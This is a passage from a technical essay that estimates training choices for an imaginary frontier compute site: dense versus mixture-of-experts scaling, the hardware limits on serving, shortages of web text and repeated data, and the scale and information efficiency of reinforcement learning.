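| Smaller model, trained for longer | 100 | 2.6 trillion | 260 trillion |
| Original Chinchilla formula | 128 | 2.3 trillion | 290 trillion |

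All these figures are for 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP. With the more cautious 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP, the numbers of parameters and tokens each fall by 13%.

The error changes slowly around the best ratio of training tokens to parameters. By the corrected formula, a dense model trained at 100 tokens per parameter reaches the same error as an ideally sized model trained with 27% less compute. But it has less than half as many parameters as a model trained at 20 tokens per parameter with the same compute.

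### Why mixture-of-experts models change the answer

A developer can add experts to an MoE model without adding FLOP. Abnar and colleagues trained MoE models with up to 98% of their experts inactive for each token, on budgets of up to 10²¹ FLOP. For the same compute, sparser models had lower error. As sparsity rose, the best model at each budget had more total parameters but fewer active ones, so it could train on more tokens. A plausible reason is that the extra experts supply much of the capacity that a dense model would get from more active parameters, so additional compute improves the model more when it is used to train on more data.

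On one reading of their charts, a model with 8 total parameters for each active one needs about three times as many tokens per active parameter as a dense model, and one with 30 needs about six times as many. Starting from Meta's 40, that gives 120 and 240 tokens per active parameter. Both numbers are rough guesses, because the imaginary site's run would use four million times as much compute as the largest of those experiments.

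For a fixed number of FLOP, the best MoE model is the sparsest one anyone has tested. Sarkar, Tang and Zha (2026), in *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal*, found the same pattern in about 150 runs at Amazon, then accounted for how efficiently such models run on real hardware. Sparser models need more memory and send more data between chips. On 512 chips, the sparsest design they compared took 1.7 times as long per useful FLOP as the densest. When they fixed the number of chips and days instead of the FLOP, the best designs left about 92% to 96% of parameters inactive, or 12 to 27 total parameters for each active one.

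The main example is a training run on 256 Nvidia B200s for 20 days. The design with the lowest predicted error has 14.5 billion active parameters out of about 330 billion in total, and trains on 1.42 trillion tokens, or 98 per active parameter. Its predicted error is lower than that of the design that keeps the chips busiest, even though it completes 36% fewer FLOP.

Sarkar and colleagues then trained four of their designs, and the ranking by utilisation matched their predictions. For much of the run, a 126-billion-parameter model had lower error than a 250-billion-parameter one for the same number of FLOPs, but the larger model did better for the same hardware time. The final gap was small enough to be noise. Their servers each had eight chips joined by fast links. Joining 72 chips this way would probably make even sparser models practical.

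Sarkar and colleagues' formula is more useful for comparing designs of similar size than for choosing the ratio of tokens to active parameters at the frontier. With 95.6% of parameters inactive, it gives about 98 tokens per active parameter at the compute of their example, but only about 3 at 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, because its exponents for parameters and data are far apart. They also warn that the data don't determine most of its coefficients individually.

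Pretraining error also doesn't fully predict how well a model performs on particular tasks. Abnar and colleagues found that denser models did better at reading comprehension than sparse models with the same pretraining error. *Optimal Sparsity of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models for Reasoning Tasks* (2025) reports that activating more experts per token improved reasoning even when pretraining error was equal. Performance on reasoning tasks peaked near 20 tokens per parameter, whereas tasks that depend on memorised facts gained from extra sparsity. A developer who wants a strong reasoning model should therefore use less sparsity than would minimise pretraining error.

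### The cost of using the model

The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that 20 tokens per parameter is the best ratio only for getting the lowest error from a fixed training budget. A developer who sells access to the model also pays to process every token afterwards, which takes about 2 FLOP per active parameter. At the GB200 rental price of $3.30 an hour, with 8-bit arithmetic and 40% utilisation, reading a million input tokens costs about $5.30 with 5.8 trillion active parameters and $2.40 with 2.6 trillion. Generating tokens costs more because memory speed limits how fast the model can produce them.

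*Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal* (2024) extends the scaling law to include the compute later used to serve users. For the imaginary site, suppose the developer wants the error that the corrected formula predicts for a dense model with 5.8 trillion parameters. A model with 3 trillion parameters can reach it by training on 300 trillion tokens, which takes 37% more compute than training the larger model. The smaller model saves about 5.5 trillion FLOP on each token it processes for users, so it uses less compute overall after about 270 trillion of those tokens, a little over twice the number used to train the larger model.

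Developers of small models use much higher ratios. Alibaba trained Qwen3-8B on 4,500 tokens per parameter. *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal* finds that models keep learning in such long runs, but more slowly than the formula predicts, so calculations like the one above become too optimistic at extreme ratios.

### How large a model the hardware can serve

Total parameters matter too, because they have to fit in memory. A chip also has to read the parameters from memory whenever it generates a token, which limits speed. These two facts are enough to estimate roughly the largest model a company can sell at a reasonable speed.

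Suppose half of the memory in each scale-up domain holds parameters, at 4 bits each, and the other half holds the KV cache, the stored results that let a model continue a conversation without processing the earlier text again. A GB200 rack has 14 TB of memory, so it can hold about 14 trillion parameters in 7 TB. A larger model has to be split across several racks, and each token has to pass through them in turn.

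Suppose that customers want 80 tokens per second, and that the model produces three tokens per pass by guessing ahead and checking its guesses. Each pass can then take at most 37.5 milliseconds. A GB200 takes 24 milliseconds to read its whole memory, so the parameters take 12 milliseconds in each rack. The KV cache adds about 12 milliseconds in total, however many racks there are, because each rack reads only the part for the conversations it is processing. With two racks, a pass therefore takes about 36 milliseconds, and adding a third would exceed the limit.

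| System | Memory | Time to read all of it | Most systems in a row | Largest model, total parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight-chip H100 server | 0.64 TB | 20 ms | 2 | 1.3 trillion |
| GB200 rack | 14 TB | 24 ms | 2 | 27 trillion |
| GB300 rack | 20 TB | 36 ms | 1 | 20 trillion |
| Vera Rubin rack | 20 TB | 13 ms | 4 | 83 trillion |
| Rubin Ultra rack (planned) | 110 TB | 12–13 ms | 4 | about 440 trillion |

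The GB300 has more memory than the GB200 but a lower limit, because it takes longer to read.

These limits are generous in one respect, because the calculation ignores delays in the network and the arithmetic. But a company can exceed them by serving a larger model more slowly or by spreading each layer's experts over several domains, as DeepSeek did with its V3 model. In Sarkar and colleagues' training tests, spreading experts beyond the fast links reduced speed.

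The size of a model also depends on how much compute developers have to train it. For a 2026 model, we assume three months of 8-bit training at 40% utilisation on 200,000 H100s, which draw about 300 MW. This provides 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. With 8 total parameters per active parameter and 120 training tokens per active parameter, the best model for that compute has 1.3 trillion active parameters and about 10 trillion in total, and is trained on 160 trillion tokens. In 4 bits, it fits in one GB200 rack, so memory doesn't limit its size.

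The 2028 estimate is based on an assumed 3 GW of Blackwell chips and 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP. Larger racks would make it practical to have 30 total parameters for each active one. At 240 tokens per active parameter, the model would have 3.7 trillion active parameters and need 900 trillion tokens. If only 200 trillion different tokens are available, the model would need 4.5 times that many. One option is to split the shortfall evenly, with 2.1 times as many active parameters and 2.1 passes through the data. The model would then have 7.9 trillion active parameters and about 240 trillion in total, well below the 440 trillion that four Rubin Ultra racks could serve. By then, compute and data would limit the size of the model more than memory would.

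The weakest assumption is sparsity, the ratio of total to active parameters. The 8-to-1 ratio for 2026 comes from rumours about GPT-4, while Kimi K2, an open Chinese model, has a ratio of about 30 to 1. At 20 to 1, with a ratio of tokens to active parameters between the two chart readings, the same 2026 compute would give about 1 trillion active parameters and 21 trillion in total. The estimate of active parameters is therefore less sensitive to these assumptions than the estimate of total size.

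Outsiders usually infer the sizes quoted for commercial models in this way. They have matched the 10-trillion-parameter estimate with Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and put GPT-5 at 300 to 900 billion parameters, but neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has disclosed the figures. One estimate for Anthropic's Opus models is 3 trillion, and Elon Musk's is about 5 trillion. Musk has more direct knowledge of his own company's models, and has said that xAI was training two at Colossus 2, with 6 trillion and 10 trillion parameters.

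With the same 8-to-1 sparsity and 120 tokens per active parameter, the imaginary site would train a model with 2.4 trillion active parameters and 19 trillion in total. Two GB200 racks could serve it within the speed limit. During training, one copy would take about 300 TB at 16 bytes per parameter, but the 1,152 chips that held a copy of the dense model have only 221 TB. The developer would have to shard Adam's averages across copies or use more chips for each copy. At 30-to-1 sparsity, the model would have 1.7 trillion active parameters and 50 trillion in total, and serving it would take four GB200 racks. Each pass would take 60 milliseconds, which would cut the speed to about 50 tokens per second. The two designs would need about 280 trillion and 400 trillion training tokens, and that much useful text may not exist.

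## Finding enough text for pretraining

The imaginary site's run needs 115 to 260 trillion tokens for a dense model, depending on the model's size, and about 280 to 400 trillion for an MoE model. Alibaba's 36 trillion for Qwen3 is among the largest totals any developer has disclosed. *Motif 3* (2026), a technical report from August, lists about 12.5 trillion, roughly 70% of it from Nvidia's Nemotron datasets. The tokenizers of the other models in the report's comparison would split the same text into more than 15 trillion tokens, so totals from different companies are only roughly comparable.

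### How much text there is

*Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022) estimates the stock of public text written by people. The current version, which gives figures for 2024, uses Google's index to represent the part of the web that search engines can reach, and estimates that the index holds 250 billion pages. An average page in Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages, has about 7,000 bytes of plain text, and a token takes up about 4 bytes. Together, these figures give about 440 trillion tokens. A simulation that allows for the uncertainty in each figure gives a median of 510 trillion, with a 95% range of 130 to 2,100 trillion.

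As a check, Villalobos and colleagues estimate the stock from how much text internet users upload, which was an estimated 180 to 500 trillion tokens in 2024. Scaling that amount by the projected number of users in each later year and adding up the yearly amounts gives a total stock of 3,100 trillion tokens. This total includes pages that search engines can't reach, so it is an upper limit on the public stock.

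Much of the public stock is too low in quality to train on. Villalobos and colleagues conclude from filtering experiments that developers can use 10% to 40% of deduplicated web text without much harm to the model. They then multiply this usable stock by 3 to 5, because a model can train on the same text several times. This gives an "effective" stock of about 400 trillion tokens, or roughly 100 trillion different tokens used four times each.

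Some developers filter far more strictly. *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (Jha, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a public dataset, DCLM-Baseline, that keeps 2.4% of a raw pool of 280 trillion tokens, or about 7 trillion. A developer who used nothing else would have to repeat it about 17 times to reach 115 trillion, which would probably be a mistake. In tests on small models, Jha, Li and colleagues found that one pass through unfiltered text gave better results than 32 passes through strictly filtered text, and they expect a filter between the two to do better than either. The usable stock of text therefore depends on compute, and a developer with more compute should accept text that a smaller developer would throw away.

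### The largest run the stock can support

At a fixed ratio of tokens to active parameters, the number of tokens grows with the square root of compute:

**tokens = √(tokens per active parameter × compute / 6)**

Ten times the compute therefore requires about 3.2 times the tokens. The table assumes 100 trillion unique tokens, and its last two columns show how large a training run would be if it used them all once or four times.

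| Tokens per active parameter | Tokens for the imaginary site | Passes needed | Largest run, one pass (FLOP) | Largest run, four passes (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20, dense | 115 trillion | 1.2 | 3 × 10²⁷ | 4.8 × 10²⁸ |
| 100, dense | 260 trillion | 2.6 | 6 × 10²⁶ | 9.6 × 10²⁷ |
| 120, MoE with 8 total parameters per active one | 280 trillion | 2.8 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 8 × 10²⁷ |
| 240, MoE with 30 total parameters per active one | 400 trillion | 4.0 | 2.5 × 10²⁶ | 4 × 10²⁷ |

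Villalobos and colleagues estimate that, at 20 tokens per parameter, a training run of about 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP would use the whole effective stock of text. Training datasets have grown about 2.4-fold a year, while the stock grows by at most 10% a year. If both trends continue, the largest run will need the whole effective stock in 2028, with an uncertainty range of 2026 to 2032. At 100 tokens per parameter, this would happen a year earlier, at about 6 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

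The size of the largest training run that the web's text can support is much less certain than the amount of usable text, because it grows with the square of that amount. If the web holds half as much usable text as estimated, the largest run is only a quarter as big.

### What a repeated token is worth

The allowance for repetition comes from *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, which covers more than 400 models of up to 9 billion parameters, trained on up to 900 billion tokens. One model with 8.7 billion parameters was trained four times on the same 44 billion tokens. Its final error was only 0.5% higher than that of a model of the same size trained once on 178 billion different tokens.

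The paper fits a formula for effective data, the number of fresh tokens that would be as useful as the repeated set:

effective data = U + U × R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*))

U is the number of unique tokens, R is the number of passes after the first, and R* sets how quickly repeated text becomes less useful. The paper estimates R* at about 15. At that value, four passes are as useful as one pass over 3.7U unique tokens, sixteen passes are as useful as one pass over 10.5U, and no number of passes is more useful than one pass over 16U.

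A later paper, *When Data Is Scarce* (Wu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026), fitted the same formula to its own runs and got a lower R* of 4.4 for ordinary dense models. At that value, four passes are worth 3.2 times the number of unique tokens, and no number of passes is worth more than 5.4 times. The choice of R* makes little difference for the imaginary site's dense model, which trains on 260 trillion tokens. Its 2.6 passes would be worth 234 trillion fresh tokens with the lower R* and 252 trillion with the higher one.

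A more basic problem is that this formula never allows extra passes to do harm. In practice, a model that sees the same text too often memorises it and gets worse at predicting new text, which is called overfitting. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, instead count repeated tokens as fresh ones and add a penalty. In its simplest form, with N parameters and a fitted constant P, it is

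penalty = P × R × N/U

The penalty grows with each extra pass and with the number of parameters per unique token. This changes how a developer should divide extra compute between model size and passes. With 500 million unique tokens and 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, the older formula recommends 950 million parameters and seven passes, while a fuller version of the new formula recommends 2.2 billion parameters and three passes. Lovelace and colleagues trained both models, and the larger one had clearly lower error. *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints* (2026) supports the penalty with separate data. Leaving out the penalty made the formula's prediction errors 1.8 to 3.4 times as large.

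Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, avoid relying on a fitted formula for the value of a repeat. They trained models of several sizes on fresh data first, so they could read off how many fresh tokens would have given the same error as each repeated run. A token in the second pass was worth 87% to 102% of a fresh one. Repeated tokens fell to half the value of fresh ones, on average, after roughly

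2.7 × (training tokens per parameter)^0.24 passes

That is about 5.5 passes at 20 tokens per parameter and 8 at 100, well above what the imaginary site's dense models need.

The order of the text also matters. When Chai and Xiong repeated one part of the dataset several times before moving to the next, the error rose by up to 0.46 bits per byte, which is a very large increase. A developer should go through the whole dataset before repeating any of it.

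The penalty may matter more in a large run. The largest model in these experiments was about 1/300 the size of the imaginary site's smaller dense model. In Lovelace and colleagues' formula, the penalty stays the same if parameters and data grow together, while the benefit of more data keeps shrinking. A penalty too small to notice in a small model could therefore cancel much of what a frontier developer gains from extra compute.

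### Repetition in mixture-of-experts models

Jha and colleagues compared dense and mixture-of-experts (MoE) models with 80 million to 1 billion active parameters. They kept the total number of training tokens fixed and reduced the number of unique tokens, so the models made more passes over the same text. Dense models got slightly worse at eight passes, and MoE models got noticeably worse at four. The MoE models still did better than the dense ones at up to 16 passes, but had fallen behind by 32.

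The damage depended on total parameters, so it was greater in sparser models. Jha and colleagues think this is because the part of the model that assigns tokens to experts settles early in training, so each expert then receives nearly the same small set of tokens on every pass and can memorise them.

*Mixture-of-Experts Can Surpass Dense LLMs Under Strictly Equal Resource* (2025) found an even lower limit of about two passes over the data for its MoE models with 7 billion total parameters. More than two passes always made them worse.

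These results suggest that repeating data could hurt the sparser of the imaginary site's two MoE designs. It has 30 total parameters for each active one and needs four passes over the data, which was already enough to hurt much less sparse models. The design with 8 total parameters per active one needs 2.8 passes, which would do some harm but is probably acceptable.

Developers can reduce the harm from repeating text by using methods such as dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training to make memorising harder. With strong methods of this kind, MoE models did better than dense ones even after more than 64 passes over the same text, though no method matched training on fresh text. Repeating scientific papers also did less harm when most of the other training text was fresh web pages, but this didn't work for code.

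Some kinds of sparsity don't make repetition worse. Wu and colleagues tested a method that keeps many of the network's connections at zero and changes which ones during training. With half of the connections at zero, R* rose from 4.4 to 6.9, so repeated text stayed useful for longer. The method spreads updates over a changing set of parameters, whereas an expert in an MoE model keeps training on much the same tokens.

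### When compute is plentiful and text is not

Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, asked how good a model can get from a fixed amount of text with unlimited compute. They used 200 million tokens of web text. With ordinary settings, making more passes over the text or adding parameters eventually made the model worse, and a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million.

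The first remedy was weight decay, which pulls every parameter slightly towards zero at each step to discourage memorising. The best setting for the largest models was over 30 times the usual one. With the best settings, error kept falling as models grew. The second remedy was to train several models separately and average their predictions, which worked better than training one larger model.

| Method, with 200 million tokens | Data the ordinary method would need for the same error |
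|---|---|
| Strong weight decay, 1.4 billion parameters | 2.09 times as much |
| Strong weight decay, unlimited parameters | 2.29 times (extrapolated) |
| Five averaged models of 1.4 billion parameters | 3.75 times |
| Unlimited models of unlimited size | 5.17 times (extrapolated) |

A company could serve customers a single model instead of all the averaged ones. Kim and colleagues trained a 300-million-parameter model partly on text generated by eight others of the same size, and it kept 83% of the benefit of averaging.

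They also tested the methods on mathematics. Starting from an existing model with 3 billion parameters, they trained eight copies, each on 4 billion tokens of mathematical text. Averaged together, the copies scored 40.6 on a set of tests, compared with 39.2 for one model trained on 73 billion tokens. The comparison slightly overstates the benefit of averaging, because the 4-billion-token runs also used smaller batches, which improved the scores on their own.

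These methods use far too much compute to apply in full to the whole web. The model with 1.4 billion parameters was 140 times the size that the Chinchilla rule recommends for 200 million tokens, and its best result took eight passes over the data. Keeping the same proportions with 100 trillion tokens would require 700 trillion parameters and over 800 times the imaginary site's compute. Kim and colleagues predict that the savings will persist with larger datasets, but they tested only up to 1.6 billion tokens.

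Milder versions take a practical amount of compute. Lovelace and colleagues found that ten times the usual weight decay cut their overfitting penalty by about 70%. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that hiding random parts of the input during training helped about as much as having 1.3 times as much unique text. If that gain held for a developer with 100 trillion tokens, it would be worth another 30 trillion.

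### Code, images, video and private text

Other sources could add more tokens than the public web, but researchers know much less about what those tokens are worth.

| Source | Estimated stock | Evidence on value per token |
|---|---|---|
| Code | no estimate here | can replace up to half of the text without harming language tasks |
| Images | 300 trillion tokens | some benefit to language when mixed evenly with text |
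| Video | 1,350 trillion tokens | no measured rate of exchange with text |
| Social media and other closed platforms | about 1,000 trillion tokens | probably well below web text |
| Private messages | about 1,000 trillion tokens | not measured |

*Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* found that models with 4.2 billion parameters did as well on language tasks when Python made up half of their 84 billion training tokens as when they trained on no code. Scores fell quickly beyond that share. The paper suggests doubling the data with code and then training on all of it four times, which would give eight times the original number of tokens. The imaginary site would need 100 trillion tokens of good code to do this.

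The other stocks in the table are from Villalobos and colleagues, who convert images and video into an equivalent number of text tokens. Adding both to the public text would make the raw stock about four times as large. Datasets are growing 2.4-fold a year, so this would delay a shortage by less than two years, even if a token of video is as useful as a token of text. Villalobos and colleagues conclude that images and video can't prevent a shortage. Their table of stocks doesn't include audio.

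Private text would delay the shortage by about a year and a half, but it is harder to use than public text. People didn't expect anyone to train on their messages, so doing so would violate their privacy and probably lead to lawsuits. The text is also divided among competing companies, so no single developer could train on all of it in one run. A company that owns a large platform has an advantage, but only with the text on that platform.

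Developers can also license books or archives, which may be worthwhile for their quality, but paying people to write enough new text is not practical. Villalobos and colleagues calculate that ten million people typing for eight hours every day would produce 70 trillion words a year, at a cost of hundreds of billions of dollars. As data gets more expensive, the cheapest way to reach a given error shifts towards a smaller dataset and more passes over it, according to *Practical Scaling Laws*.

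### When the shortage begins

The previous section's estimates for 2026 and 2028 come from a pessimistic projection that runs to 2031. It assumes a supply of 200 trillion unique tokens, perhaps half of them text, and a training ratio of 120 tokens per active parameter through 2027 and 240 from 2028. It again assumes that developers split any shortfall in tokens evenly between making more passes over the data and using more active parameters.

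| Year of model | Training compute (FLOP) | Tokens wanted | Compared with the supply | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 1.3 × 10²⁷ | 160 trillion | 0.8 times | 1 |
| 2027 | 6 × 10²⁷ | 350 trillion | 1.75 times | 1.3 |
| 2028 | 2 × 10²⁸ | 900 trillion | 4.5 times | 2.1 |
| 2031 | 2.2 × 10²⁹ | 3,000 trillion | 15 times | 3.9 |

On these numbers, the shortage begins in 2027 and is serious by 2028. Developers can still train the models, but each one has more active parameters than it would with unlimited text, so it costs more to run. The 2031 model would have about four times as many active parameters.

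Villalobos and colleagues are more hopeful. They agree that public text alone can't support growth beyond this decade, but they expect developers to adopt other sources, including model-written text, before it runs out. They also point out that better training methods have cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of about 2.5 each year, partly by using data better. If that continues, the number of tokens in a run will matter less.

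The two sides mostly agree on how much text exists. Two passes through 200 trillion tokens make 400 trillion, the same as the effective stock in *Will we run out of data?*. **They disagree about how many tokens a model needs for each active parameter.** At 20 tokens per parameter, 400 trillion tokens are enough for a run of 4.8 × 10²⁸ FLOP, more than twice the compute projected for 2028. At 240 tokens per parameter, they are enough for only 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, the size of the imaginary site's run.

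The figure of 240 is weakly supported, because it comes from a rough reading of charts by Abnar and colleagues. It also depends on how sparse the model is, and a developer who is short of text can build a less sparse one. On the same reading, a model with 30 total parameters per active one performs like a dense model trained with six times the compute, and a model with 8 performs like one trained with three times the compute. Choosing 8 instead of 30 therefore halves the effective compute but requires about 30% fewer tokens. A shortage of text therefore reduces the benefit of extra compute well before it makes a larger run pointless.

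For the imaginary site, the less sparse MoE design is the better choice. Training it on 280 trillion tokens would take 2.8 passes through 100 trillion different tokens, or 1.4 passes if the developer can find 200 trillion. Training the same design on five such sites together would require about 630 trillion tokens, or three to six passes through the same supply of text. In experiments so far, that much repetition has damaged MoE models.

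## Spending compute on reinforcement learning and generated data

When text runs short, a company can use its compute to make more training material. Reinforcement learning (RL) needs only tasks and a way to score the model's attempts. A company can also have one model write text for another to learn from.

### From attempts to updates

Suppose a model tries a programming task 16 times and 4 of its programs pass the tests. GRPO compares each attempt's score with the group's average, here 0.25, so a success is 0.75 above average and a failure is 0.25 below. These differences determine how strongly the update raises or lowers the probability of the tokens in each attempt. According to SemiAnalysis, the number of attempts per question ranges from a few to hundreds.

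Generating rollouts is slow because the model must write each token before it can start the next, whereas pretraining text already exists and the chips can process all its tokens at once. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a technical report from the Chinese electronics company Xiaomi, gives an average of 110,000 to 150,000 tokens per rollout for a mixture of tasks that includes software and office work. If the model writes 130,000 tokens at 80 per second, one rollout takes 27 minutes, plus the time its tools take to run. By comparison, a pretraining step at the imaginary site takes 4.5 seconds. More chips allow more rollouts to run at once, but they do little to shorten each one.

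Memory speed limits generation more than arithmetic speed does. In 8-bit arithmetic, a GB200 can do about 620 calculations in the time it takes to read one byte from memory. Each parameter takes one byte and needs only two calculations per token, so a dense model has to process about 310 tokens per pass to keep the arithmetic units busy. An MoE model with 8 total parameters for each active one needs about 2,500, because the chips read every expert but each token uses only a few. Each rollout normally contributes one token per pass and takes up memory for its KV cache. Xiaomi eases the problem with a small extra network that guesses the next seven tokens, which the main model checks in one pass.

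The share of hardware used for rollouts varies a lot. *PEARL* (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on software tasks, and rollouts took 81.8% of the running time even though they had four times as many chips as training. Xiaomi spent 43.8% of the RL budget for its larger model, MiMo-V2.6-Pro, on rollouts, 43.5% on training and 12.7% on grading. Xiaomi runs enough rollouts at once to fill the chips' memory. When enough rollouts have finished to make a batch, it also pauses the unfinished ones and resumes them in the next round, so a few very long rollouts don't delay the rest.

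Most large RL runs are now asynchronous: some chips keep generating rollouts while others update the model. *MOLT* (2026) measured a 2.4-fold speed-up over the synchronous version. But the updates then use rollouts from an older version of the model. The software corrects for this by weighting each token by how much more or less probable it is under the new model, but the weights become unreliable as the two versions diverge. In one large study, described below, the best limit on this lag was eight updates. If no part of a 27-minute rollout may be more than eight updates old, updates have to be at least 3.4 minutes apart. A rollout of a million tokens, the longest Xiaomi allows, takes three and a half hours at the same speed, so updates would have to be at least 26 minutes apart.

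### A month of RL at the imaginary site

Suppose the owner uses 30 of the 100 days for RL on the MoE model with 2.4 trillion active parameters and 19 trillion in total. Each update uses a batch like Xiaomi's, with 1,568 tasks, 16 rollouts per task and about 3.2 billion tokens. The update itself takes 6 FLOP per active parameter per token, or 4.6 × 10²² FLOP. If training gets 43.5% of the site's capacity, as it did at Xiaomi, an update takes about five minutes. At that rate, the owner can run 8,600 updates in 30 days, using 215 million rollouts and 27 trillion tokens.

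This work would be much easier to spread over several sites than pretraining. A distant site needs the latest parameters, which take up 19 terabytes at 8 bits each, and sends back only finished rollouts. Delivering new parameters every five minutes takes about 0.5 terabits per second. Exchanging gradients between two halves of the site in pretraining was estimated to take 62 to 410 terabits per second, even though that estimate was for a much smaller model.

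Older hardware is less useful than this suggests. By the earlier estimate, eight-chip H100 servers can run a model of only about 1.3 trillion total parameters at 80 tokens per second. They could generate rollouts for a smaller model, run tests or grade attempts. But they would be too slow for a 19-trillion-parameter model, so the company would need NVL72 racks at the other sites too.

The owner may also find it hard to keep its own chips busy. At this pace, about 135,000 rollouts are in progress at any moment. If they are spread over 44% of the site, and each copy of the model takes up two racks, each copy handles fewer than 100 rollouts at once. Even if each rollout contributes eight tokens to a pass, a copy processes fewer than 800 tokens at a time, and it needs 2,500 to keep its chips busy. A developer could generate on fewer chips and use the rest for training, but would then need larger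 batches or more frequent updates to keep the training chips busy.

### The S-shaped curve

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, asked whether the early part of an RL run can predict the rest. According to Interconnects' *How to scale RL*, predicting the learning curve was already a "poorly kept secret" among developers, but one that was hard to copy. Khatri and colleagues used more than 400,000 chip-hours on GB200s, mostly to train a model with 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems. They fitted this curve to its score on 1,000 problems held back from training:

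**score gained = (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)**

R₀ is the score at the start, A is the ceiling and C is the compute used so far. C_mid is the compute at which the model has reached half of its possible gain, and B sets how steeply the score rises. B was about 2 for ScaleRL, the study's final recipe. With that value, a model reaches 80% of its possible gain at twice C_mid and 94% at four times C_mid. Beyond that, more compute can add only the remaining 6% unless the developer raises the ceiling.

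The largest run used 100,000 chip-hours, and a curve fitted to the first half closely predicted the second half. The method also worked for a mixture-of-experts model, where a curve fitted to the first 16,000 chip-hours predicted results up to 45,000. Based on three repeats of the same run, the error in the curve's ceiling was about 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Choice | Main effect |
|---|---|
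| 32-bit arithmetic in the output layer | ceiling rose from 0.52 to 0.61 |
| Newer formulas for turning scores into updates | higher ceiling |
| Rollouts of up to 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 | slower at first, higher ceiling |
| Larger batches | slower at first, higher ceiling |
| Larger MoE model | passed the 8-billion-parameter model with a sixth of its RL compute |
| Letting generation and training overlap more fully | faster, similar ceiling |
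| How scores are averaged and rescaled | mostly speed |
| 8 to 32 attempts per task, with the same total batch | almost none |

These effects don't add up. When Khatri and colleagues started from ScaleRL and undid one choice at a time, most versions reached nearly the same ceiling and differed mainly in speed. The 32-bit output layer made little difference to the 8-billion-parameter model there, but it still helped the MoE model. A fix that raises the ceiling of one recipe therefore may not raise the ceiling of another.

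Several methods that looked better in short runs had lower ceilings. This is a good reason to fit curves before committing a large site, but the curves would have to be extrapolated very far. The imaginary site's 460,000 chips could complete the whole study in 52 minutes and its largest run in 13 minutes, so a month of RL there would be about 3,300 times as large as that run.

### Results from 2026

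Xiaomi spent $2.6 million on RL for MiMo-V2.6-Pro, which has 42 billion active parameters. The model's score on DeepSWE, a test of software engineering, rose steadily from 58.4 to 72.6. A smaller model gained 17 points for $0.9 million. The tasks were far more varied than those in ScaleRL and included computer security and web design. This makes *MiMo-V2.6* the best published evidence that RL keeps improving models on tasks other than mathematics problems with a single right answer.

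Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) reports that success on training tasks grew in proportion to the logarithm of the number of RL steps, and that scores on unseen tasks also rose smoothly. Meta published the curves without enough detail for outsiders to check them. If every step uses the same amount of compute, a logarithmic curve means that each tenfold increase in compute adds the same gain.

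Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested the logarithmic and S-shaped curves against each other in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*. They fitted both curves to the first 200 steps of two runs, then continued training to step 350, nearly doubling the compute. Over the first 200 steps the curves were almost indistinguishable. Afterwards, a model trained only on mathematics followed the logarithmic curve more closely, while one trained on mathematics and code levelled off as the S-shaped curve predicts. Both curves predicted mathematics scores well but were less reliable for coding and planning, even over this modest increase in compute.

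Much longer extrapolations have worked in video games. In *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026) predicted results for runs with up to 100 times as much compute. They had to replace the game score with a ranking based on simulated matches between trained agents, because raw scores didn't rise smoothly. In one of their two games, the best model size shrank for a while as compute grew. They attribute this to a known problem in which learning one part of a task interferes with learning another. They also doubt that every environment has a scaling law.

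A better pretrained model also benefits more from RL. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* pretrained models of 5 million to 1 billion parameters on chess games, then used RL on puzzles. Models with lower pretraining error scored higher after the same amount of RL, and models pretrained on more tokens improved faster. For a 20-million-parameter model judged on its first attempt at a puzzle, the best share of compute for RL rose from 5% to 32% as total compute grew. But when models had 16 attempts to solve a puzzle, larger ones often did better with more pretraining.

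### How little a rollout reveals

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, made the best-known case against relying on RL in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), published by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. He argues that a model can learn 1,000 to 1,000,000 times less information from an hour of RL than from an hour of pretraining.

The argument rests on a simple calculation. If a model succeeds with probability p, learning whether an attempt succeeded gives it, on average, this much information:

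information in bits = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

A pass-or-fail grade on a rollout gives the model at most 1 bit of information when its chance of passing is 50%, 0.47 bits at 10% and 0.08 bits at 1%. In pretraining, each token carries about 3 bits if the model's loss is about 2 nats per token. A rollout of 1,000 tokens therefore yields at least 3,000 times less information than the same amount of text, and a rollout of 130,000 tokens yields at least 390,000 times less. The imaginary site's 215 million rollouts would give the model at most 27 megabytes of information in a month, while the 280 trillion tokens of pretraining would give it about 100 terabytes.

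*How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* also looks at test results for OpenAI's reasoning models. Ord finds that matching the gain from using 100 times as much compute to answer each question typically takes 10,000 times as much RL compute. He extends this to the gain from a full GPT generation, which used to take 100 times as much pretraining compute. Other researchers estimate that using 1,000 times as much compute per question has the same effect. RL needs twice as many factors of ten, so it would take about 1,000,000 times as much compute.

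Ord attributes past gains to RL starting from a very low base. Khatri and colleagues note that DeepSeek's R1-Zero used 100,000 chip-hours of RL, or 3.75% of its pretraining compute. A month at the imaginary site would provide about 8,000 times that amount of RL compute. By Ord's figures, that is nearly enough for a gain equal to using 100 times as much inference, but repeating the gain would take thousands of such sites.

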